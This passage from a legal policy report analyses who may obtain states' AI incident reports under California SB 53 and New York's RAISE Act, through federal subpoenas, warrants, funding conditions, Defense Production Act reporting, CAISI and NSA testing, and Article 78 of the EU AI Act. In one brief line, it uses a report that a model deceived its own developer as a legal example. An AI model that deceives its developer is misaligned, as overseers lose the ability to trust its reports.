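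California is now likely to collect more information. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September, amid alarm over the rogue AI incidents, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On November 18 the state published recommendations, prepared in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services, to expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's development. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists no proposal that would limit what officials may do with the information they receive.

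If California adopts the proposals without changing the sharing clause, officials will be able to send more incident reports to federal agencies. Independent test results could reveal even more, because they would describe what a model can do before anything has gone wrong. The current clause does not cover these results, so the Legislature would have to decide who may see them.

The Office's first annual summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature. New York's first summary is due a year later. Neither law requires these summaries to include how many reports the state sent to federal agencies.

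## Federal demands for information held by states

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let state officials send AI reports to federal agencies but don't require it. If a state office refuses, a federal agency can try to compel it, and a state confidentiality law will rarely defeat a valid federal subpoena or warrant. Even so, states have won most of their recent court disputes with the federal government over voter and food-assistance records, because judges found that federal law did not entitle the agencies to the records they demanded.

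### Federal supremacy and the rule against commandeering

Under the Supremacy Clause of the U.S. Constitution, judges must follow valid federal law when it conflicts with a state's constitution or statutes. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court relied on federal supremacy to stop Maryland from taxing a bank that Congress had created. If California made every AI report secret and Congress validly required states to produce them, the federal law would prevail. But a letter from the FBI or a cabinet secretary is not itself a law, so it can't override state law unless a federal law supports it.

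The rule against commandeering also limits Congress, which cannot order state governments to run federal programmes. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court struck down a provision that made states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress directed or take ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it ruled that Congress could not make local law-enforcement officers check the backgrounds of gun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it applied the rule to prohibitions as well, holding that Congress could not forbid states to legalise sports betting.

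It is less clear whether the rule protects a state's existing files. The *Printz* majority left open whether Congress may require states merely to provide information. In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Court let Congress require state courts to send the federal government records of Native American children's adoptions. But it relied on the historical duties of courts, which an emergency-services office does not share. A state could argue that finding, copying and redacting records is work for a federal programme, but the argument would be weak if the demand covered only a few one-page incident reports.

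*Reno v. Condon* (2000) suggests that Congress could strengthen a firewall by limiting how states share AI reports. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a federal law restricting what state motor-vehicle offices may do with drivers' personal information, because the law regulated states as owners of databases and did not make them regulate their own citizens. Unlike a state law, a similar statute for AI reports could also bind the federal agencies that want the reports.

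### From a request to a search warrant

| Method | Legal basis | Does it reach a state office? | Is a state confidentiality law a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | None needed | Yes, but the office may refuse | Yes |
| Funding condition | Congress's spending power and the law creating the grant | Yes, if the state wants the money | Not against a valid condition, though the state can give up the money |
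| Administrative subpoena | A statute giving the agency subpoena power | Only if the statute covers states | Usually not |
| Grand jury subpoena | The grand jury's power to investigate federal crimes | Yes | Usually not |
| Search warrant | A judge's finding of probable cause, under the Fourth Amendment | Yes | No |
| Lawsuit | A federal law giving the government a right to the records | Yes | Not if that law requires disclosure |

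An agency can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge, but it needs a court to enforce the subpoena if the recipient refuses to comply. The court then asks whether the agency has authority to investigate the subject, whether the demand is specific enough and whether the records are relevant. A state office can first object that the subpoena law does not cover it, because many of these laws apply to any "person", and courts normally presume that this word does not include a state.

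Congress can remove that objection. The Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over industry for national defence, lets the government subpoena information it needs to administer the act. The U.S. Code (2021) defines "person" in the act to include "any State or local government or agency thereof". An agency would still have to connect an AI report to the act's purposes, and the act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them. By contrast, the federal cyber-incident law lets CISA subpoena companies that fail to report but exempts state governments.

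Federal grand jury subpoenas are harder for states to resist. A federal grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, and prosecutors usually draft its subpoenas. In 1978, a federal appeals court in Chicago rejected the Illinois attorney general's argument that state sovereignty protected his office's records from a grand jury subpoena. State secrecy laws don't necessarily protect records either, because federal courts apply federal rules of privilege in criminal cases. In *United States v. Gillock* (1980), the Supreme Court refused to let a state senator use a legislator's privilege to keep evidence out of his federal bribery trial.

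The office can ask a judge to quash a subpoena that is unreasonable or oppressive. In 2026 a grand jury sought the home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers of people who worked on the 2020 election in Fulton County, Georgia. The judge who considered the county's objection called the breadth of the demand "staggering" (*In re Grand Jury Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena for a single AI incident report would not be too broad in this way.

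The prosecutor would need a possible federal crime to investigate. A report of stolen model weights describes one, but a report that a model deceived its own developer may not. Grand jury material is normally secret, but since 2001 prosecutors have been able to share foreign-intelligence information from it with intelligence, military and national-security officials. An agency without subpoena power could therefore receive a report that was subpoenaed in a theft case.

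A warrant leaves the state the least room to object, because agents take the records before the owner can argue about it. The FBI used one early in 2026 to seize Fulton County's records of the 2020 election. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FBI's Fulton County 2020 investigation fails to deliver so far* (2026), earlier investigations had debunked every claim in the FBI's affidavit or found no evidence of wrongdoing. A federal judge called parts of the affidavit "troubling" and "defective in some respects", but let the FBI keep the records. Lawfare also found flaws in the warrant, some of them fundamental.

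The Census Bureau could cite a federal confidentiality law in response to the FBI's 1980 warrant, but a state official in California or New York would have only a state law to cite.

### What national security letters reach

A national security letter is a demand that the FBI can issue in counter-terrorism and counter-espionage investigations without first asking a judge. It often comes with an order not to tell anyone. Because of that secrecy, the letters might seem the obvious way to get an AI report, but Congress has authorised them only for particular records:

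- Telephone and internet companies' records of who their subscribers are, and their billing records.
- Customers' records at banks and other financial institutions.
- Credit-reporting agencies' files on consumers.
- Financial, credit and travel records of government employees with access to classified information, in some investigations of leaks.

An AI incident report is not one of the kinds of record that a national security letter covers. A state office that runs its own email system might count as a communications provider, but a letter would give the FBI only account holders' names, addresses, length of service and billing records, not the reports in their mailboxes. New York's AI office belongs to a department that regulates banks, but that doesn't make its files bank records. The business-records power the FBI has had since section 215 lapsed is also too narrow, because it covers only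 carriers, hotels, storage firms and vehicle-rental companies.

The FBI could still use a letter to learn something about an incident from another source, for instance by asking a telephone company which numbers a developer's engineer had called.

### The Justice Department's suits for voter rolls

In the summer of 2025 the Justice Department asked nearly every state for election records. It wanted unredacted voter lists, including dates of birth, driver's licence numbers and partial Social Security numbers. Many states refused, and the department sued 30 states and the District of Columbia, according to ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026). By October 16, 2026, judges had issued final rulings in 26 of the 31 cases, four were undecided and one state had settled. ProPublica reports that courts have thrown out the vast majority of the cases. Republican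 presidents appointed 12 of the 26 judges, including eight appointed by President Trump, so the losses are hard to explain by the judges' party ties.

Michigan's case was the first to reach a federal appeals court. The state had supplied the public version of its voter list but withheld the personal details, arguing that state and federal law exempted them from disclosure (Congressional Research Service, *United States v. Benson*, 2026). On appeal, the Justice Department relied only on Title III of the Civil Rights Act of 1960. This law requires election officers to keep, for 22 months after a federal election, records relating to registration and voting that "come into" their possession. They must produce these records if the Attorney General makes a written demand stating its basis and purpose.

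The federal government had respectable reasons for wanting the list. Other federal laws require states to make a reasonable effort to remove voters who have died or moved, and identifying numbers make it easier to find duplicates. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) argued that it was protecting public confidence in elections. Congress had also passed Title III because state and local officials were withholding evidence that they had stopped Black citizens from voting. An AI office might similarly use secrecy to hide its failure to act on a warning.

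In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled two to one for Michigan in *United States v. Benson* (2026). The majority held that the voter list had not "come into" the Secretary of State's possession, because state officials had created it. It reasoned that a baker comes into possession of flour and eggs, but not of the cake she makes from them. The majority also found that none of the department's three letters stated both a basis and a purpose. It did not rely on Michigan's confidentiality law for its decision.

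The dissenting judge answered that the list consisted of individual records that had come from outside, so the government could have them in combined form. He also thought that Title III covered at least some records that officials create. Under a similarly worded federal law, the majority's distinction would not protect the reports that companies send to an AI office. It could apply only to summaries that the office wrote itself.

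Michigan's victory may not last. When the Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in August 2026, Judge Eric Murphy wrote for four judges that the Justice Department could fix the defects in its demand by sending a new letter asking for the individual voter records behind the list. He also doubted the majority's reading of "come into his possession". Five more judges dissented from the refusal, so nine judges of that court have questioned or rejected the reasoning that protected Michigan's list. Democracy Docket, an outlet critical of the lawsuits, reported that the administration hoped to win at the Supreme Court (Rivas, *With nothing but losses*, 2026). Congress could also amend Title III to include the lists.

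Title III's confidentiality rule would not stop the Justice Department from passing Michigan's list to Homeland Security once it had the list. The rule bars the Attorney General from disclosing the records except to Congress, courts, grand juries and "governmental agencies". A federal judge in Pennsylvania, quoted by ProPublica, thought officials' public statements showed that they wanted the data partly for immigration enforcement.

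No comparable federal statute gives the Justice Department a general right to the AI reports that states collect. If the department sued for them today, it would need to find a law that does.

### The Agriculture Department's demand for food-assistance records

A federal agency can also use funding to put pressure on a state. Congress may attach conditions to grants, but under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the conditions must be clear, related to the purpose of the spending and otherwise constitutional. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court added that Congress could not threaten to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid money to make it expand the programme. An agency also needs Congress's permission to impose a condition.

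The Agriculture Department tested these limits in May 2025, when it demanded state records from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food. States decide who qualifies and keep the applications. The demand covered records going back to January 2020, including names, addresses and Social Security numbers. The department was following the March 2025 order against information silos, which also sought "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

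The department said it wanted to check eligibility and find overpayments and fraud, which is a normal concern for a government that funds the benefits. A person who claims in two states at once may be easier to catch if one agency can compare both files. The states replied that the department was assembling a database for other purposes, such as immigration enforcement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture* adds that the states noticed the department had removed from its website an assurance that it would not use applicants' information for that purpose.

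In August 2025 the department warned California that it could lose up to $338 million for each quarter it refused. The figure for Illinois was nearly $134 million. Both amounts appear in *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2026), an order by Judge Maxine Chesney of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Nevada had joined the lawsuit against the demand but had already handed over its data, so the judge excluded it from the protection she granted. A state's secrecy law does little to protect the people in its files if state officials decide to comply.

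Chesney blocked the penalties in October 2025. She held that the SNAP law permits states to share applicants' information with certain recipients but does not require them to. In an earlier order, she had noted that the law limits disclosure to people "directly connected with" running assistance programmes and similar work, while the department had announced plans to share the data more widely. The states were thus protected by a federal statute that limits the purposes for which the data can be shared.

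The department tried again that November under another section of the same law, which gives it access to state records under security protocols agreed to by both sides. It attached a protocol and wrote that the states could not object in good faith, since other states had accepted it. The states objected to the terms on use and disclosure. The department revised those terms and gave the states two weeks to accept or begin losing money.

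In February 2026 Chesney blocked that demand too. The department had to agree on a protocol before it could insist on access, and it had not done so. She also found that the proposed terms might let the data reach recipients the law excluded. The duty to agree on security terms first gave the states a legally enforceable reason to refuse. A federal law on AI reports could contain the same condition.

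The states had argued that the demands commandeered their staff and resources, but Chesney decided the requests for injunctions based on the wording of the SNAP law. So neither her rulings nor the Michigan decision settles whether the Constitution protects a state's files from a clearly worded federal demand.

The Agriculture Department and the Justice Department have since brought separate suits for the records of Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania. In August 2026 Chesney declined to stop them, holding that the law requires such enforcement actions to go ahead where each state agency is located (Mealey's, *States, D.C. Can’t Enjoin 4 USDA SNAP Data Suits Despite Issue Overlap*, 2026). A Michigan judge then paused the suit there until the California court rules on the same central question (Law360, *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling*). In another dispute,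 a judge sided with 20 states in June and halted a range of new conditions on SNAP funds (ABC News, *Judge halts Trump administration efforts to impose conditions on SNAP*, 2026).

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act depends on a federal grant, so a federal agency would have to threaten to withhold money meant for something else. California's Office of Emergency Services is fairly exposed because it distributes federal disaster and homeland-security grants, and Congress could plausibly argue that incident reports relate to homeland security. New York's Department of Financial Services is less exposed because it gets most of its money from the companies it regulates, although the federal government could still threaten to withhold the state's other grants.

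### If federal law displaced the state laws

Congress could also end the reporting duty itself by pre-empting state law, which means overriding it with federal law. It can do this expressly or by passing a law that conflicts with the state's.

President Trump cannot pre-empt SB 53 by executive order alone, so his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including those that make developers report information in ways that may violate the First Amendment. States with such burdensome laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national AI reporting standard that would pre-empt conflicting state rules.

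The administration argues that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and that one state's law can govern developers everywhere. This argument has some merit, since a large developer covered by both SB 53 and the RAISE Act must already report the same incident twice on different deadlines. But those two laws are similar and apply to few companies.

The task force's arguments in court would be of mixed strength. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban pork from cruelly confined pigs even though most of the farms were in other states. That ruling weakens the claim that a state law is invalid because it affects business elsewhere. The Federal Communications Commission can pre-empt state rules only where Congress has given it authority, and laws written for telephones and broadcasting probably do not cover AI models.

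The First Amendment argument is more serious. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked California from making social-media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. California could answer that an AI incident report describes a physical danger or a security failure, much like a report about a faulty product.

Congress has not enacted a general ban on state AI laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. Supporters then failed to get a similar measure into that year's defence bill. The December order directed the President's advisers to draft a new proposal that would spare state laws on subjects such as child safety, but it did not list catastrophic-risk reporting among those subjects. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026.

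If Congress displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, developers would no longer have to file new reports with the state, but the state would still have the old ones. A federal agency that already had copies could keep them. State rules on preserving records would probably stop officials from deleting the originals.

The confidentiality of those originals would depend on how Congress wrote the law. A provision that only freed developers from state reporting duties should leave the public-records exemptions in place, because those exemptions govern the state's own files. But if Congress voided each state act as a whole, the exemptions could disappear with the duty to report. Officials would then have to rely on general protections for trade secrets and security information, and a newspaper could challenge whether those protections covered each report. California would also lose its requirement to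 consider the risks before sharing and its need-to-know rule.

Congress could prevent this with a short clause that keeps the original confidentiality terms in force for reports companies have already filed. It could also require the state to return or destroy those reports once any investigation has ended.

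## AI reports to the US Commerce Department and to the EU's AI Office

A federal agency doesn't need to demand AI reports from a state if developers have to send reports to it directly. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the Commerce Department until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order relied on a defence statute, and the department planned to use the reports partly for defence. Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act puts a duty of confidentiality on everyone who applies it, under Article 78, but it leaves national security to the member states.

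### What developers had to report

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could do well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A proposed rule that the Commerce Department published in the Federal Register (2024) lists what the order required from their developers:

- Current and planned training, and the measures protecting it from attack.
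- Who owned and held each model's weights, and how they protected them.
- The results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and any fixes the company made.
- Other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each one had.

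The department first collected this information through a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. The proposed rule would have added quarterly reports. A company would have told the department about any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The government could therefore have learned about a model before its training began, whereas SB 53, which uses the same threshold, requires incident reports only after something has gone wrong. The department expected at most 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

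The rule never took effect. In July 2026 the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, still had no AI section in the part the department had proposed to amend.

### Defence as the stated purpose

Congress had not passed an AI reporting law, so Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act's power to demand information extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defence (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*).

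The department therefore had to justify its questions as defence needs. It said that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to make their equipment more accurate, and that the government must be ready to ensure that American companies' models were "available to the defense industrial base". Knowing which models companies were planning would help officials decide whether to encourage particular kinds. Safety tests would show how far military suppliers could rely on a model, and cybersecurity details would show which were secure enough to build into their products.

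Other purposes were protective, such as preventing foreign adversaries from stealing models or using them to develop weapons. The department's lawyers may have stressed military uses because the statute required a link to defence. Even so, a purpose limitation would have done little to help a developer keep its reports from the military, because helping defence officials choose a model was one of the purposes for which the department collected the test results.

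The office in charge, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, was also used to working for the military. It studies industries at the request of other agencies, and under a 2015 Commerce Department rule, it and the requesting agency jointly choose which companies to survey. The 2024 proposal lists the Defense Department, the armed services and the Department of Homeland Security among the agencies that make such requests.

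### The Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause

The act, at 50 U.S.C. 4555(d), bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that the President deems confidential or that the company that reported it asks them to keep confidential. The 2015 rule treats every survey answer as confidential, so a company doesn't have to ask. An official who wilfully violates the act's ban faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

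The protection ends if the President determines that withholding the information "is contrary to the interest of the national defense". Presidents have delegated this decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who passed it on to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, so one official below cabinet rank can lift the protection. Even section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act required a written request from the head of the agency that wanted the records, but the Defense Production Act does not. Neither the clause nor the 2015 rule requires the department to notify the company.

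The exception would be hard to use for an antitrust case or a tax audit, because the Under Secretary would have to explain how secrecy harmed the national defence. A military or intelligence agency could make that argument far more easily, so the clause protects least against the agencies that most worry critics of AI reporting.

It is also unclear whether sending a report to another agency counts as disclosing it. From 1953 to 1992, the same section had a separate paragraph on the files of the Office of Price Stabilization, which controlled prices during the Korean War. That paragraph barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Because Congress mentioned other agencies there but not in the general clause, a government lawyer could argue that the general clause covers only releases outside government. On that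 reading, the Pentagon could receive a report without any finding by the Under Secretary. But the Justice Department's 1981 opinion on exporters' information supports the opposite reading, because it made routine sharing with security agencies depend on a similar finding by the Secretary of Commerce.

Trump's revocation of the order ended the reporting duty, but the answers companies had already given remained protected. The clause covers anything the government obtained under that section of the act, and no President can repeal it by executive order. Neither the clause nor the 2015 rule requires the department to delete old answers, though. The clause is also temporary, like the act's main powers. If it lapsed, prosecutors could still charge an official for an earlier leak, but a company would have to argue that its right to confidentiality still applied.

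While the act remains in force, a President can use it to bring back AI reporting without a vote in Congress. Companies would then report under the same defence exception.

### The Trade Secrets Act

No specific confidentiality statute covers most of the information that companies give federal agencies. The default rule is the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, which makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or certain financial details "to any extent not authorized by law". An offender must be fired and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Most of what a developer would want to protect in an incident report probably counts as information about its operations.

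The Trade Secrets Act does not prohibit disclosures "authorized by law", which include any disclosure that a valid law permits. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the carmaker tried to stop a Defense Department agency from releasing reports about the company's hiring of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can authorise a disclosure only if Congress gave the agency power to make such a rule and the agency followed the required procedures. An agency's general power to manage its own files was not enough. On that reasoning, an internal memo would not be enough either, and an executive order would need support from a statute.

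The Court also held that a company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself. The company can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information, but it has to learn of the decision first. Agencies commonly warn companies before releasing their documents to the public, but a company is much less likely to hear about a transfer between two agencies.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which succeeded the Federal Reports Act of 1942, an agency may give another agency information it has collected if the disclosure is "not inconsistent with applicable law". This creates a circularity with the Trade Secrets Act, which allows disclosures that another law authorises. An official who wants to share a report can cite the Paperwork Reduction Act as that authority, but a cautious official could answer that a general permission shouldn't override a criminal law. As under the 1942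 act, the penalties for unlawful disclosure also apply at the receiving agency, but they do not restrict how that agency uses the information.

More specific laws can also authorize agencies to share reports. One statute will require federal agencies to send CISA the cyber-incident reports they receive, and the sharing clause in the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would also provide such authority. The Trade Secrets Act deters employees from leaking a developer's report to a competitor, but it does little to stop a civilian agency from sharing that report with the Pentagon.

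### Voluntary arrangements in late 2026

Since the revocation, the federal government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements with developers. Information that a company provides voluntarily is not "obtained under" the Defense Production Act, so the act's confidentiality clause probably does not cover it. The company can still rely on the Trade Secrets Act and whatever terms it has negotiated.

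The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before and after their release. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do, which reveals considerably more than a one-page incident report.

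CAISI's arrangements also bring security agencies into the testing. Evaluators "from across government" may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. When the government set up the task force in November 2024, its members included the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). The agreements allow testing in classified environments. The announcement gives no limit on how the evaluators' own agencies may use what they learn.

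The agreements may contain such a limit, since a large company's lawyers would probably ask for one. But a new government can renegotiate such terms. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

The executive order of June 2026 that Leicht described, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a second testing programme. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure.

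A requirement on use could be a real firewall. For example, it could let the NSA test a model for dangerous hacking skills but forbid the agency to use the results to plan its own operations. However, the order does not define what counts as appropriate, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government, so a company would have to rely on a separate agreement. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

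The detailed terms are in a framework that the administration finished by its August 1 deadline but did not publish. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, asked in September for the framework to be released. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but argued that the framework's standards, structure and operation should be public, partly because Congress was considering its own AI law.

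The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Secrecy may be reasonable for the NSA's hacking tests, since a developer could train a model to do well on them. Secrecy about who may receive the results is harder to justify. A company that has agreed to the terms presumably knows them, but outsiders cannot check whether the terms restrict the military, or notice if officials later loosen them.

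The White House accord of September 29, 2026 raises fewer questions about sharing because it keeps safety information inside the companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes no duty to report to the government, and President Trump called the two-page accord morally binding. The accord still creates new documents. An auditor's account of the flaws in a company's controls would interest an investigator for the same reason the FTC wanted St. Regis's census forms, and the accord does not protect it from a subpoena.

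No published term in any of these arrangements clearly limits which agencies may receive a developer's information or what they may do with it. The closest is the June order's reference to "appropriate" requirements.

### What Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, the AI Office oversees developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. These developers must report serious incidents to it "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. Under SB 53, a developer has to report such a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

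Article 78 of the EU's AI Act has governed the confidentiality of these reports since August 2025. The Digital Omnibus amended parts of the act in July 2026. The Commission's original proposal for the amendment would not have changed Article 78 or the act's national-security exclusion. The provisions described here are those adopted in 2024. The Commission's updated text of the act, including *Article 74* on regulators' access to documents, marks the passages that the amendment changed.

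The opening paragraph of *Article 78*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, imposes a duty to protect trade secrets and source code on the Commission, the national authorities that supervise AI products, the bodies that certify those products, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". That last category would include an outside expert whom the AI Office hires to test a model.

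*Article 78 Confidentiality* also requires them to protect "public and national security interests". This is a reason for stricter secrecy when a report explains how to get a model to design a weapon. An official might also cite these interests as a reason to warn a security service, though the article lists them among the things confidentiality should protect.

Under *Article 78.2* (myctrl.tools), authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess a system's risk and exercise their powers. They must keep the data secure and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such duty. Deletion could matter a great deal if the law later changed, as census law did in 1942, because a new law can't expose a report that an office has already deleted. The main weakness is that the AI Office decides when it no longer needs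 a report, and it might want to keep old incidents on file for as long as it supervises the company.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published the opposite complaint, that Article 78 is too demanding for regulators. The act does not define "strictly necessary", and a narrow reading could leave an authority without evidence it needs. A developer could use the phrase to resist a request for internal test results, but would have more trouble using it to withhold an incident report, because the act requires that report.

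Article 78 does not expressly limit how authorities use the information they collect. Under EU competition law, by contrast, information the Commission collects in a cartel investigation "shall be used only for the purpose for which it was acquired". The AI Act's deletion rule implies a similar limit. Even the competition rule would do little to stop an intelligence service from using the information to find leads. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use companies' answers to the Commission as evidence for another purpose. But the authorities did not have to suffer "acute amnesia", and could take what they had learned into account when deciding whether to open their own investigation.

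The rules on exchange between authorities mostly protect the state. The third paragraph of Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. An authority must consult the one that supplied the information before disclosing it, but only if police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use the AI system concerned and disclosure would endanger public and national security. These exchanges also exclude sensitive operational data about the same bodies. The paragraph does not keep developers' reports from the police.

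Under the last paragraphs of *Article 78*, authorities may still exchange information and issue warnings, and people must still supply information that a member state's criminal law requires. The Commission and the member states may also send confidential information abroad, but only to "regulatory authorities" in countries with an adequate confidentiality agreement. This would exclude a foreign intelligence agency as a direct recipient. What a foreign regulator could do with the information afterwards would depend on the agreement.

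### Member states' security services

Article 2 of the act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. It also leaves member states' powers over national security unaffected, whichever body exercises them. This follows the EU's founding treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

Because of the exclusion, the AI Act cannot govern what a French or German intelligence service may collect under its own country's law, but the exclusion does not give the service a right to read the AI Office's files. A service that takes no part in applying the act also has no duty under Article 78, so national law would govern how it could use any report it obtained.

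How easily a service could obtain a report depends on who holds it. The AI Office has strong protection because it is an EU body. A protocol to the treaties makes the EU's archives inviolable and exempts its buildings from search, so a national police force could not seize reports with a warrant the way the FBI seized Fulton County's election records. The treaties also forbid current and former EU officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, including information about companies.

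A judge can sometimes overcome that protection. In 1990 a Dutch magistrate investigating fraud in the fishing industry wanted the Commission's inspection reports, and the EU's Court of Justice ordered the Commission to cooperate unless it could show an overriding reason to refuse. An intelligence service that wanted to know what a model could do, with no judge or suspected crime involved, would have a much weaker claim, although the Commission could still choose to help.

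The Commission can also be liable for breaking a confidence. Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly reported its anti-competitive practices to the Commission. Documents that the Commission handed over helped the company identify him, and Swiss police arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of his losses.

Reports held by national authorities are more exposed, because each country chooses its own authority and writes its own rules on sharing with the security services. Italy gave AI supervision to its National Cybersecurity Agency, which answers to the prime minister and took over some functions from the intelligence services in 2021. The agency must follow Article 78 when it applies the AI Act, but its staff also have national-security duties, so it may have both a permitted and a forbidden use for the same file,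 as with ICE and the tax addresses.

If a national law required such an authority to give its AI files to an intelligence service, the government would cite Article 2. A developer could cite Article 78 and *Privacy International*, a 2020 judgment in which the Court of Justice applied EU law to British rules that made telephone companies hand data to the intelligence agencies. The Court held that a national-security purpose does not by itself put a measure outside EU law. But it relied on the rules' imposing duties on private companies, and distinguished them from action that a state takes directly. A transfer between two public bodies looks more like direct state action, so the developer might well lose.

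## Lessons from other safety regulators for an AI law

An AI regulator can't promise, as the Census Bureau does, never to take action against the people who answer its questions, because it collects incident reports so that somebody will act on them. Regulators of cars, medicines, aviation and computer networks face the same problem, and an AI law could borrow a drafting technique from each.

### Vehicle-safety records

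In the late 1970s, while investigating General Motors for possible unfair and deceptive practices, the Federal Trade Commission wanted confidential information that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had collected under the vehicle-safety law. The Office of Legal Counsel advised in 1977 that NHTSA could not hand it over. NHTSA asked the office to reconsider, and the office's *Disclosure of Confidential Business Records* (1980) reached the same conclusion.

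The law let officials disclose such information to colleagues "concerned with carrying out this title", or in a proceeding under it. The FTC's investigation fit neither exception. NHTSA suggested that sharing would do no harm if the FTC kept the information secret, and would save General Motors from supplying it twice. The office replied that Congress had meant to protect companies from other agencies as well as from the public. It placed the law among the "Required Report Statutes", which make companies report facts that may damage them and offer some confidentiality in return. The office wrote that companies may fear law enforcers even more than competitors, and cited the decline in answers to census surveys after the St. Regis decision.

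The protection had exceptions. Congressional committees could see the information, and the office said subpoenas could authorise the disclosure of trade secrets. The FTC's founding law of 1914 also let the President direct any department to give the commission its information about a company. The bill's sponsor had described the President's approval as a safeguard, added because the first draft would have let the FTC take whatever it wanted. The office thought Presidents would use the power too rarely to make companies less cooperative, but that is little reassurance if the President wants the information.

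An AI law should copy the practice of listing permitted recipients by the work they do. The wording has to be explicit because the office later became more willing to let agencies share information. According to its headnote, the Department of Justice's 1981 opinion *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* interpreted that Act's confidentiality clause as banning only publication. The Commerce Department could therefore give security agencies any exporters' information that the Paperwork Reduction Act allowed it to share, without first making a finding about the national interest.

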